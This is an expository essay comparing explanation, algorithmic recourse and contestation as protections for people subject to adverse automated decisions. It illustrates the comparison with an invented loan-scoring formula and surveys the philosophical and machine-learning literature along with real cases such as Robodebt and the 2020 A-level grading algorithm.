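# Contestability and recourse versus explanation in the oversight of AI decisions

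## What a person can be offered after an adverse AI decision

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. The person the decision is about is the decision subject, and the company or public body that uses the system is the deployer. An adverse decision denies the decision subject something or takes it away. After such a decision, the deployer can explain why it made the decision (explanation), advise the person on how to get a different result next time (algorithmic recourse), or let the person challenge the decision and get it corrected (contestation). Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these protects people best. Some think all three come too late and that the effort should go into preventing bad decisions.

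### An invented loan scheme

Suppose that a city runs an emergency loan scheme and scores each applicant with this formula:

score = 2 × monthly income (in hundreds of dollars) − 3 × missed payments in the past two years − 4 × debts (in thousands of dollars)

The city approves everyone who scores 20 or more, so 20 is the threshold. The formula is the model, the rule that turns facts about a person into a score or prediction. Those facts (here income, missed payments and debts) are its features. Anyone can check a formula with three features by hand, but real models are usually larger, with multipliers that a computer has fitted to past data, and some contain millions of internal variables.

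One applicant has a monthly income of $2,000 and debts of $4,000, and the city's file shows four missed payments. The score is 40 − 12 − 16 = 12, so the city refuses the loan. But three of the four missed payments belong to someone else with the same name.

Mistakes of this kind are common enough that the credit industry has a name for them, "mixed files". The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warns about them in *What are common credit report errors that I should look for*. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a US advocacy group, cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which one consumer in five had a verified error in their credit report and one in 20 had a serious one. Those figures include all types of error, so the share of mixed files must be smaller. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König,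 2026), such errors last because applicants typically know only the information they entered themselves, while the lender also uses databases and public records they never see.

### Three responses to the refusal

The city could explain the refusal by telling the applicant that debts took 16 points off the score and missed payments took off 12. This is a feature attribution, which gives each feature its share of the result. The city can calculate the shares for this simple formula by multiplying, but for a complicated model, engineers estimate them afterwards with a separate method, which produces a post-hoc explanation. One widely used method, LIME, generates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores.

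Another way to explain the refusal is to describe what would have had to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form, the counterfactual explanation, for automated decisions. In their example a bank turns down someone who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. A statement like this changes some of the inputs, holds the rest constant and reports the new result, so the bank can produce it without describing the model's inner workings. Many such statements can be true of one decision. The city could truthfully tell its applicant any of these:

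- With $2,000 less debt, you would have got the loan.
- With $400 more monthly income, you would have got the loan.
- With three fewer missed payments, you would have got the loan.

Only the last one draws attention to the faulty part of the file. If a city picked the debt statement, it would be telling the truth, but the applicant would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

The debt statement also works as advice, which is called algorithmic recourse. If the applicant pays off $2,000 of debt and applies again, the score becomes 40 − 12 − 8 = 20 and the city approves the loan. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), which introduced recourse to machine learning as a formal problem, defines it as a person's ability "to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model", so the person has to change. The paper considers only changes to "actionable" features,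 which the person can alter, and notes that the resulting actions do not reflect the principal reasons for the prediction. In the loan scheme, nobody can undo a missed payment, only wait for it to pass the two-year limit, so a list of things to do now would leave out the one feature the city got wrong. The applicant, who needs an emergency loan, could spend a month's income following the advice and never learn about the other person's payments.

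In a contestation, the applicant tells the city the refusal was wrong. They show that three of the missed payments are not theirs, and the city corrects the record to one missed payment. The score becomes 40 − 3 − 16 = 21, so the city reverses its refusal. The applicant has not had to pay anything or change anything about their life, although finding and proving the error may have taken time.

| Response | What the applicant learns or does | Score | Other person's payments |
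|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Learns that debts cost 16 points and missed payments 12 | 12, refused | Stay on file |
| Algorithmic recourse | Pays off $2,000 of debt and applies again | 20, approved | Stay on file |
| Contestation | Shows that three missed payments are someone else's | 21, approved | Removed |

Everything the city has told the applicant is true of the model. Debts and missed payments lowered the score, paying off $2,000 would raise it to 20, and a record with one missed payment gives 21. The formula worked as designed, but the city put wrong data into it. The explanation and the advice both take that data as given, so only the contestation corrects the error.

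A remedy is whatever puts a wrong decision right. Here that means correcting the record and reversing the refusal, and an applicant who had paid late fees while waiting for the money might also ask for compensation. Correcting the record may not be enough to reverse the refusal. If the applicant could prove only two of the three errors, the city would correct the file to two missed payments, the score would rise to 18, and the refusal would stand. The applicant would then need to pay off another $500 of debt to reach 20, which would combine contestation with recourse.

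A decision process is contestable if a challenge like this is practicable and can succeed. Contestability usually depends on human review, in which someone at the city with the authority and information to change the decision looks at the case again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean providing information that a layperson can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked.

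A challenge can also fail when the evidence looks good. ProPublica (2026), the US investigative newsroom, reported on Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by roughly 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager confirmed that she did not owe it, but the three big credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit reports, still refused to remove it. When people complain about a bureau through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the bureau can grant relief, such as changing the report, but otherwise it generally closes the complaint with an explanation. Experian granted relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025, so for most complainants the process ended with an explanation. The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate and come from firms that charge customers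 to dispute accurate entries, so the fall does not show how many people with real errors went without help.

### The two meanings of "recourse"

In ordinary and legal English, someone who seeks recourse wants help against a wrong. Merriam-Webster's legal definition of *recourse* is the act of turning to someone or something for assistance, "especially in obtaining redress", or a means to an end such as a remedy or justice. A lawyer who heard that the loan scheme "provides recourse" would expect a complaints office or a court, but a machine-learning researcher could mean only that the applicant can reach 20 points by paying off debt, even if there is nobody to complain to.

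The research literature has not always distinguished recourse from contestation. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) lists the field's definitions of recourse, all of which concern getting a better outcome, and then describes legal recourse, the steps that people and companies take to remedy legal difficulties, as similar. Its example is a software engineer whose bank has refused her a mortgage. She asks why the bank rejected her and what she can do to get the loan in the future, but not whether the bank was right.

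In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) object to the technical use of the word "recourse". They argue that researchers have "co-opted" its most ordinary meaning, which causes confusion and may make advice about changing oneself look more ethical than it is. The objection seems fair, at least for readers outside computer science. The applicant who pays off $2,000 to get around a clerical mistake has recourse in the technical sense but has received no redress.

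Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, define recourse broadly, as a systematic way of reversing unfavourable decisions, so it includes appeals as well as advice on what to change. Which kind a person needs depends on why the decision went against them. Someone who has defaulted on several loans needs "recourse narrowly conceived", a list of changes to make. Someone whose file wrongly shows a default on a loan they repaid in full needs an appeal to have the data corrected. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think that a person in a system full of errors with no appeal is just as badly off as a person in an error-free system with no understandable way to get a better result, and perhaps worse off.

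Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also draft a refusal letter that offers both routes. It describes a profile that would have succeeded, invites the person to appeal if they believe their profile should already match it, and otherwise gives them a date by which to make the changes. This improvement takes little effort, but it depends on which profile the deployer puts in the letter. If the city wrote "debts of $2,000", the applicant would know that they owe $4,000 and would see nothing to appeal. If it wrote "one missed payment" instead, they would see a reason to appeal.

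### Reasons, future decisions and past decisions

An explanation concerns the reasons for a decision, while recourse and contestation aim at a better result. Huang and Grote call recourse forward-looking because it aims to change a future decision, and contestation backward-looking because it aims to change a past one. These labels refer only to purpose, so someone planning their next application may still need to know which features decided the last one, and someone contesting an old refusal may point to a policy change that the deployer has since approved.

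The two also start from different beliefs about the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues put this in terms of what the lender is trying to find out, namely whether the applicant would repay. A person who follows recourse advice accepts that they were a bad risk and tries to become a good one, so that both the decision and the fact behind it change. A person who contests maintains that they would have repaid all along, and wants the decision to match a fact that was already there. (Which kinds of error ought to overturn a decision is a harder matter, on which writers differ.)

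Recourse, as Huang and Grote describe it, presumes a cooperative setting in which the applicant sees no problem with the decision and trusts the advice. Contestation is adversarial. The applicant suspects a mistake, and the deployer may not want one found, since a proven error can damage trust in it or expose it to legal claims.

Contestation is not the better response in every case. If all four missed payments were the applicant's own, the record would contain no error to correct. The applicant could still object that the formula itself is unfair, but advice about the debt would probably help them sooner. However, the applicant and the city may not know whether all four missed payments were the applicant's own.

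Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different result later. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think it best to treat these aims separately, because a statement that serves one can fail another. The loan scheme supports their view. The sentence about debt is good advice but poor grounds for a challenge. The applicant has excellent grounds in the sentence about missed payments, which is useless as advice.

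### Four positions

Those who put explanation first hold that people most need to understand why a deployer decided against them, and that this understanding helps them plan and speak up for themselves. Those who put recourse first hold that people need a dependable way to turn a refusal into an approval, because without one they cannot plan their lives around institutions that decide by algorithm. Advocates of a right to contest hold that a person must be able to get a wrong decision reversed. Many of them draw on due process, the legal requirement that the state give notice and a fair chance to be heard when it deprives someone of a protected interest. Advocates of prevention hold that individual rights come into play only after the harm, and that deployers or independent bodies should test a system and its effects before anyone has to complain. In the loan scheme, that would mean checking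 how the city matches payment records to names before it scores any applicant.

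## The case for explanation: people need to know why

Advocates of explanation argue that banks, employers and public agencies owe people an account of their decisions because most people cannot avoid dealing with these institutions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives an influential version of this argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which covers opaque human bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

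### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Since such limits are a burden, each has to meet three conditions before it counts as a right:

- It protects an interest that is important, widely shared and under threat.
- It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its cost is tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject it.

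The case for explanation rests on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. Vredenburgh divides it into representation (having a say in what the rules are), agency (knowing the rules well enough to meet them) and accountability (getting mistakes and unfairness put right). In the invented loan scheme, telling the city that its formula punishes debt too heavily is an example of representation. Paying off $2,000 to reach the threshold is an example of agency, and getting someone else's missed payments removed is an example of accountability. The interest therefore includes what people want from both recourse and contestation.

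Vredenburgh thinks this interest matters most in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid. The people at the top make the rules and have discretion in applying them, while knowledge of how things work is scattered among the staff. Vredenburgh compares this with criminal punishment, which most people consider legitimate only if the offender had a chance to obey the law. Opaque systems take away people's chance to follow the rules. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to evaluate its teachers and used the results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers who were fired could find nobody to tell them why.

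The second condition is harder to meet, because evidence of wrongdoing might protect people just as well as an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told Behm, who had bipolar disorder, that he had scored "red", the lowest result. No employer had explained its decision, but this one piece of evidence was enough for his father to complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

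Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people with the same score would not have realised they could object to the test itself. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score probably does not know that employers use the score as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. They can question the practice only once they know the reason for it.

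For this reason, Vredenburgh asks for normative and causal explanations, not just a list of the features that counted. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case. A causal explanation states what people generally have to do to satisfy the rule. The city could tell applicants that it deducts points for debt because heavily indebted people repay less often (normative), and that reducing their debts generally makes repayment easier (causal). Neither statement describes how the model calculated a particular score.

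### The cost of explaining

The third condition concerns the burden of providing explanations. A short, general explanation is easy to provide but may be too vague to use. A personal one would be more useful, but the institution would have to document every decision in detail and collect a lot of information about each person. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a high-level description of the rules, along with free help from experts in using it.

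An Australian welfare scheme suggests that a general description of how a system works can be enough to contest a decision. The government's algorithm spread each person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and sent debt notices where the average looked too high for the benefits they had received. If someone earned A$26,000 from six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six, the algorithm assigned them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had no income and correctly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken notices without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

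Some models have no simple rules to describe, and a post-hoc explanation of them may be inaccurate. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call these explanations "fool's gold" and recommend models that people can interpret directly, even if such models are sometimes less accurate. Vredenburgh partly agrees, arguing that when the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, the right to explanation rules out procedures that give people no opportunity to understand how to meet the rules. When the system distributes benefits, Vredenburgh accepts that a more abstract explanation may be enough.

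Other philosophers think that even this asks too much, among them Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*. As Huang and Grote summarise the objection, a right to explanation demands more transparency than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice provide. It would create a double standard by holding algorithms to a test that traditional decision-making does not have to meet. Karlan and Kugelberg conclude that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists.

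Vredenburgh's argument avoids part of this objection because it applies to human institutions too. Some of them already have to give reasons (British employers must do so for a dismissal if the employee asks), which suggests that the requirement is manageable. Requiring more of automated systems may also be justified, since automation can remove the person who used to explain decisions. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks, people were denied benefits for "failure to cooperate". A state senator, Vi Simpson, pointed out that they had previously been able to call a caseworker and find out which paper or signature was missing. Those calls informally served the same purpose as a right to explanation.

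The double-standard objection seems strongest against a demand to trace a model's inner workings, because no human official can do this for their own judgement. It is weaker against a demand to state the rule and the reason for it. The objection also has some force in hiring, where employers often reject people without saying why. Vredenburgh does not claim that all or most labour-market decisions require an explanation.

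### Who can use an explanation?

Grote and Paulo (2025) object that people need statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly. Counterfactual explanations are easier to follow, and Huang and Grote cite research suggesting that children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve. But a person can understand the sentence "with $2,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" without knowing whether the decision was right.

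Vredenburgh's free experts would resemble caseworkers or union representatives, who explain an institution's decisions and also argue on people's behalf. They would see many cases, so they could notice patterns that no single client could. An adviser who saw every applicant with Behm's test result, for example, would soon notice that employers were systematically rejecting them.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk warns that officials often do not understand the systems they use, so they depend on outside specialists to interpret the technical details. These specialists, who often come from the companies that built the systems, have their own interests and can choose what to tell the public. Counterfactual explanations do not need an interpreter, but Pamuk thinks they make people dependent on the state instead. Pamuk's example is a child protection agency that tells parents they could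 keep their child if they moved home or had mental health treatment. The parents could not check whether this advice made sense, and with so much at stake they would have little choice but to follow it.

Pamuk's warning applies less to the advisers Vredenburgh has in mind, who would work for the decision subject and would mostly need to know how the institution operates. A good welfare adviser does not have to understand a neural network. However, if the deployer pays these advisers, they may be reluctant to criticise it.

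### Judging whether a rule is acceptable

Knowing a rule also lets people argue about it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, find three reasons in the literature for wanting explanations. Explanations show respect for the person, help people get a different result, and expose the basis of a decision so that others can judge it. They point out that only the last reason is about whether the decision was justified. They quote the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who observes that people may disagree about whether to use an interpretable model, but with one they cannot interpret "it is not even possible to have the conversation."

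Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and found that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. In the hospital data, pneumonia patients with asthma really had done better, because those with asthma monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and received faster, more focused treatment. A hospital that trusted the rule could have sent high-risk patients home. Anyone with basic medical knowledge could tell that something was wrong, but only because they could see the rule.

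Selbst and Barocas then suppose that the model had linked the risk to skin cancer instead. A doctor would have no obvious way to tell whether the pattern was real or an accident of the data. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complicated to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. Explanation methods deal with inscrutability but do little about nonintuitive rules, which matter because machine learning is valuable partly for finding patterns that nobody would have guessed.

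Selbst and Barocas argue that to judge a rule like that, people need to know how the developers arrived at it, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. This matters even for a simple model like the loan formula. If the city had deducted two points for every $1,000 of debt instead of four, the applicant would have scored 40 − 12 − 8 = 20 and received the loan, even with the other person's missed payments on file. Someone reading the formula can see that the city chose four, but not whether it had a good reason to.

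### The main reason for a decision

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a 65-year-old whose bank uses an AI system and refuses them a loan. Two counterfactual statements are true of the decision:

- If you had been five to ten years further from retirement age, you would have received the loan.
- If you had had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year, you would have received the loan.

Suppose that age had the most weight in the decision. The statement about age is useless as advice, since nobody can become younger, but it explains more than the statement about debt. It shows the applicant that the bank held their age against them, which they might want to challenge. The statement about debt gives them something to do but leaves out the main reason for the decision.

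Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use such cases to defend an "understanding-first" view, which holds that it is ethically better to give people explanations aimed at understanding than explanations aimed at recourse. They define understanding something as grasping the core factors it depends on, not only the peripheral ones. A ripe apple, for example, falls mainly because its stem has weakened and the Earth's gravity pulls it down. The moon has a slight influence too, but someone who knew only about the moon would not understand why apples fall. Understanding can also help people plan. The 65-year-old might try another lender instead of spending years paying off debts.

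Recourse tools leave out impossible changes, such as becoming younger, but Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would allow them in counterfactual explanations if the model treats age that way, because the aim is to describe the model accurately.

One objection is that every true counterfactual provides some understanding. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this but think a remote one provides an almost trivial amount. A harder problem is deciding which of several true reasons is the main one. They reply that true reasons can differ in influence, but they offer no method for ranking them and admit that counterfactual methods may be unsuitable for this. They would give people who only want advice both statements and label the second a recommendation. They also want developers to commit in advance to a method for selecting explanations, so that it is harder to pick whichever one is convenient.

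Huang and Grote think that someone who wants to contest a decision needs more than the main reason for it. An applicant who would have succeeded had only their race been different has grounds for a challenge, even if other features weighed more. In the loan scheme, likewise, the applicant lost the most points for debts, so a city that gave only the main reason would leave the error hidden. The understanding-first view is convincing if it requires deployers to always include the main reason, but less so if it allows them to give only that reason.

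### Explaining one decision and disclosing a whole system

Each of these explanations concerns one decision and goes to one person. A deployer can also publish information about the system as a whole, such as what data it uses, how accurate it is for different groups and what outside auditors found. One format is the model card, a short document that describes a model's performance and the value judgements behind its design.

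Edwards and Veale (2017) argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that an individual right to explanation is probably not the remedy people are looking for. Data protection law gives rights to individuals, but algorithmic harms typically come from how systems classify groups. A profile compares a person with everyone else in the data, so explaining one person's result may not reveal that a system treats a whole group badly. They add that in finance and credit, transparency rights have not necessarily led to justice or effective remedies. They fear a "transparency fallacy", which they describe in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) as "an illusion of remedy". They would put more effort into building better systems from the start, and into giving regulators and civil society organisations the power to review whole systems.

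Edwards and Veale accept that some form of explanation is often essential for challenging a company. Their argument also gives a reason to disclose more about systems, because outside reviewers cannot assess a system they know nothing about.

Information about a hiring procedure's overall results can protect people who never complain. As a rough test, the EEOC treats a procedure as suspect if it selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer hires 50 out of 100 applicants from one group and 30 out of 100 from another. The second rate is 60% of the first, well below the threshold. The employer could give each of the 70 rejected applicants in the second group a true explanation of their own result, and none of them would see the pattern that anyone with the totals could see. If the employer then changed its procedure,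 future applicants would benefit even if they never heard of the problem.

The same would be true of the loan scheme. If the city announced that it matches payment records to applicants by name alone, a debt adviser or a journalist could point out the flaw. Correcting it would help everyone who shares a name with someone who missed payments, including people who had assumed the refusal was their own fault.

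There are also democratic reasons to give explanations to the public, not only to the people who ask. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that it must be possible for governing power to be widely known and challenged. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, notes that people cannot decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness unless they know how a system works, including how much a characteristic like race contributes to its decisions.

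Pamuk doubts that publishing technical information achieves this. On this view, the public needs a system-level justification, in which officials say what they want the system to achieve, how well it does so and who gains or loses, and then defend those choices in public. Pamuk differs from Vredenburgh, who argues that the right to explanation belongs to individuals.

Pamuk's best example is the algorithm that the UK government used in 2020, after the pandemic forced it to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. The algorithm predicted grades from each school's past results, the ranking of its students and earlier exam results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Such a student might have learned from a counterfactual explanation to aim for a higher rank in their class, but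 would have learned nothing about the unfairness. The government explained that it aimed to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of past years, which allowed people to see which choices had produced the result. After widespread protests, the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned. According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no law, so students would have struggled to overturn it on legal grounds.

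Disclosure worked less well in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The system's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions and found that staff had reduced the disparities by distrusting the scores. The dispute remained largely among academics, and Pamuk blames this on county officials not giving a public justification. Families under investigation were also less able to make themselves heard than the students, a whole year of whom received their grades at the same time and could protest together. Such families are poorer on average and have good reason to keep quiet.

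Even a full public account of the loan scheme would not show the applicant the error in their own file or get it corrected. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about state benefits. A person who knows why they were refused cannot use that knowledge to overturn the decision without an appeals process, and an appeals process does little for people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

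## The case for recourse: people need to be able to change the outcome

An applicant who is refused a loan may understand the decision, have no grounds for an appeal and still need the loan. Advocates of algorithmic recourse start from this situation. Computer scientists have developed methods to find changes that would get such a person approved, and to identify people whom no change can help.

### Finding the cheapest action

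In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed generating counterfactual explanations by searching for the profile most similar to the applicant's that the model would approve. The differences between the two profiles become the explanation. This basic search can return a profile that the applicant could never have, such as that of someone ten years younger.

Ustun and colleagues therefore changed what the computer searches for. Instead of the nearest approved profile, it looks for the cheapest action that would get this person approved:

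minimise cost(a; x)
subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's list of features, a is a list of changes to them, f is the model and +1 means approval. A(x) is the set of changes open to someone with those features. A person's race can't change, a person can gain a PhD but not lose one, and the number of credit cards has to be a whole number.

The cost function represents the effort a change requires, and it must assign higher values to larger changes. In the invented loan scheme, the applicant with 12 points needs eight more. Each extra $100 of monthly income adds two points, and each $1,000 of debt repaid adds four. If those two steps are equally hard for the applicant, repaying $2,000 takes two units of effort and earning $400 more a month takes four, so the computer recommends repaying debt. The recommendation would be different for someone who has no savings but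 can easily get extra shifts. The city rarely knows an applicant's circumstances this well, so its cost function is partly a guess.

Ustun and colleagues propose giving people a list of options, which they call a flipset. In their example, a refused applicant could go from five credit cards to three, reduce their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. Any one of these changes would be enough to reverse the refusal. They suggest that US lenders include such a list in the notice the law already requires them to send after refusing credit.

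Their software solves the problem in under a tenth of a second, and either finds the cheapest action or proves that none exists. They also work out when a linear classifier, a model that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, leaves nobody without recourse:

- If people can change every feature the model uses, and the model does not give everyone the same decision, everyone has recourse.
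- If the features have no upper or lower limits, one changeable feature is enough, because a large enough change in it can outweigh all the others.
- If every feature has limits and at least one is unchangeable, some people may have no recourse.

Few features can change without limit in practice, and a guarantee of recourse based on them can be useless. A model that would approve someone if their income rose from $50,000 to $1 million technically offers recourse, but the person is unlikely to be able to use it. Removing every unchangeable feature would give a real guarantee, but Ustun and colleagues note that such features can make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate.

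### Actions have side effects

This formulation adds the chosen changes to the applicant's profile and leaves the rest as it was, but in real life changing one feature often changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine an applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would be that the applicant needed a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

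Suppose, however, that people in this population save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 would also add $3,000 to the applicant's balance, and the total would be 85,000 + (5 × 28,000) = 225,000. The applicant therefore needs a raise of $10,000 rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual.

Side effects can also make good advice fail. The applicant in the loan scheme would reach 20 points by earning $400 more a month. But if the better-paid job requires a car, and the applicant borrows $2,000 to buy one, they gain eight points for income, lose eight for debt and still have 12.

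To account for this, Karimi and colleagues treat an action as an intervention in a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on others. Their method sets the feature the person acts on to its new value, recalculates every feature that depends on it, and then runs the lender's model. It recommends the action that leads to approval with the least effort. They prove that changes copied from a counterfactual explanation are guaranteed to work only if the changed features do not influence any others.

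The equations are hard to get right. A lender's records may show that people with higher salaries have more savings, but this does not prove that a raise would increase anyone's savings. In their separate survey of the field, Karimi and colleagues point out that nobody can determine a causal model from such records alone. They found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed produce counterfactual explanations, not causal recommendations.

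### People whom no action can help

Another applicant to the loan scheme earns $2,000 a month and owes $4,000, and the city's file shows ten missed payments. Their score is 40 − 30 − 16 = −6. Even if they earned $2,200, the most they could, and paid off all their debts, they would score 44 − 30 = 14. This is a fixed prediction, a result that the person can do nothing to change. They can only wait, and at least two of the missed payments would have to pass the two-year limit before they could reach 20.

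*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) introduces recourse verification, a way to find such people. An auditor first writes down constraints that nobody would dispute, such as that people cannot get younger, or that adding two years of account history also makes them two years older. A computer then lists every profile the person could reach within those constraints and runs the model on each one. If every result is a refusal, the prediction is fixed. The method works for any model because it uses only the model's outputs, but it requires features with a limited number of possible values.

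Fixed predictions can arise even when a developer has done nothing obviously wrong. Kothari and colleagues give the example of 150 loan applicants described only by whether they have applied before and whether they are 60 or older. The most accurate rule approves everyone except the 42 people who are 60 or older and have applied before, though 15 of them would have repaid. They cannot become younger or undo an earlier application, so none of them can do anything to get approved.

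They then tested three types of model on three consumer finance datasets. The table shows the percentage of refused people who had no recourse.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (FICO) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures probably understate the problem, because the constraints ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. Real applicants also have limited income and time, and some have children to look after.

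The differences between models matter because a lender can choose which one to use. On the home equity data, XGBoost and random forest were about equally accurate, but 31% of the people refused by random forest had no recourse, compared with 22% for XGBoost. A lender could therefore help many applicants with almost no loss of accuracy, but only if it tested the models for recourse before choosing one.

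Existing recourse tools often missed these cases. Two of them recommended impossible actions to between 2% and 58% of refused people, depending on the dataset and model. One was the software from Ustun and colleagues, which handles limits on single features but not rules that link several features. When Kothari and colleagues applied only simple constraints to the home equity data, about 99% of refused people appeared to have recourse. A lender using such a tool might believe that it was giving almost everyone a way to change the decision while recommending impossible actions to many of them.

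A fixed refusal can also perpetuate itself, because lenders learn who repays only from the people they approve. Someone the model always refuses never gets the chance to prove it wrong. Kothari and colleagues link this to the 26 million "credit invisibles" in the United States, whose creditworthiness is unknown. In content moderation, by contrast, fixed predictions are desirable, since a spammer should not be able to get past a filter by changing a few words.

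Recourse verification checks one person at a time, so an auditor can miss types of people who are not in the data. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, search instead for whole groups in which no one can change their prediction. Their method, ReVer, works only for linear classifiers, but it takes a few seconds and needs no personal data. They used it to examine 155 subgroups in the home equity data, each of people with the same unchangeable traits. An auditor who checked only the people in the training data would have wrongly cleared 37% of these subgroups.

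Lawless and colleagues also examined a Pennsylvania tool that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The scoring rules are public, and anyone with fewer than five points counts as low-risk. ReVer found two groups, defined only by age and gender, that the tool could never rate as low-risk, even if their records were clean. Judges might still think age is relevant to the risk of reoffending. But it would be useless to advise a young man to improve his rating by staying out of trouble.

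### A good that people need in many possible situations

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call recourse a "modally robust good", meaning that it benefits people across many possible situations, not only the one that occurs. On this view, even someone whose application succeeds has reason to want recourse.

Two people can have the same score in the loan scheme even though only one of them can count on recovering from a setback. Suppose the first earns $2,000 a month, has one missed payment and owes $4,000, for a score of 21 (40 − 3 − 16). The second earns $1,200, has one missed payment and owes nothing, which also gives 21 (24 − 3). The city would approve both. If each missed another payment, both would fall to 18. The first could return to 20 by paying off $500 of debt. The second has no debt to pay off, so if their income cannot rise, they would have to wait for a missed payment to expire.

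Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think this security is essential for two parts of a good life: the ability to carry out plans over many years, and trust in the institutions those plans depend on. People train for a profession because they expect employers to recognise the qualification, and save for a deposit because they expect a bank to lend to them on terms they can understand. If they know they will have a workable second option when a decision goes against them, they can take on projects that would otherwise be too risky.

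They argue that this matters most for people who already live precariously. Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme described earlier, led to nearly half a million false accusations of fraud. According to Alfano, it affected almost 5% of the country's households, and some people lost their homes. Many victims lacked the legal or technical knowledge to show what had gone wrong.

However, those victims needed the government to withdraw a false debt, not advice on how to behave differently. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano can include them because they define recourse broadly enough to cover appeals. Their argument therefore supports appeals at least as strongly as it supports the methods that computer scientists call recourse. It also explains what is wrong with fixed predictions, since a person who could reverse a decision only by changing their parentage or national origin has no basis for planning.

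The argument implies that a refusal should come with a way to get approved that the person could reasonably follow, and that people should be able to rely on this in advance. It does not imply that everyone should eventually get a loan, since someone who cannot repay may be worse off with one.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, regards recourse as a major advance but objects that it usually begins only after someone has fixed the goal, such as admission, credit or a job. Ji describes a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI then reduces the number of junior programming jobs. Step-by-step advice on getting such a job would not help the student decide whether to keep pursuing one. The objection fairly limits the philosophical argument for recourse, but it applies less to an emergency loan, where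 people usually know what they need.

### Changing the score without changing the facts

The city uses its score to predict whether applicants will repay. Suppose the applicant with 12 points borrows $2,000 from a cousin, uses the money to pay off recorded debt, and reapplies. Their score rises to 20, but they owe as much as before.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance from improvement. Acceptance means getting the model to approve a person, while improvement means changing the fact the model is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a hospital screens visitors by using their symptoms to estimate whether they have Covid. A visitor could take cough drops and get in, but would be just as infectious.

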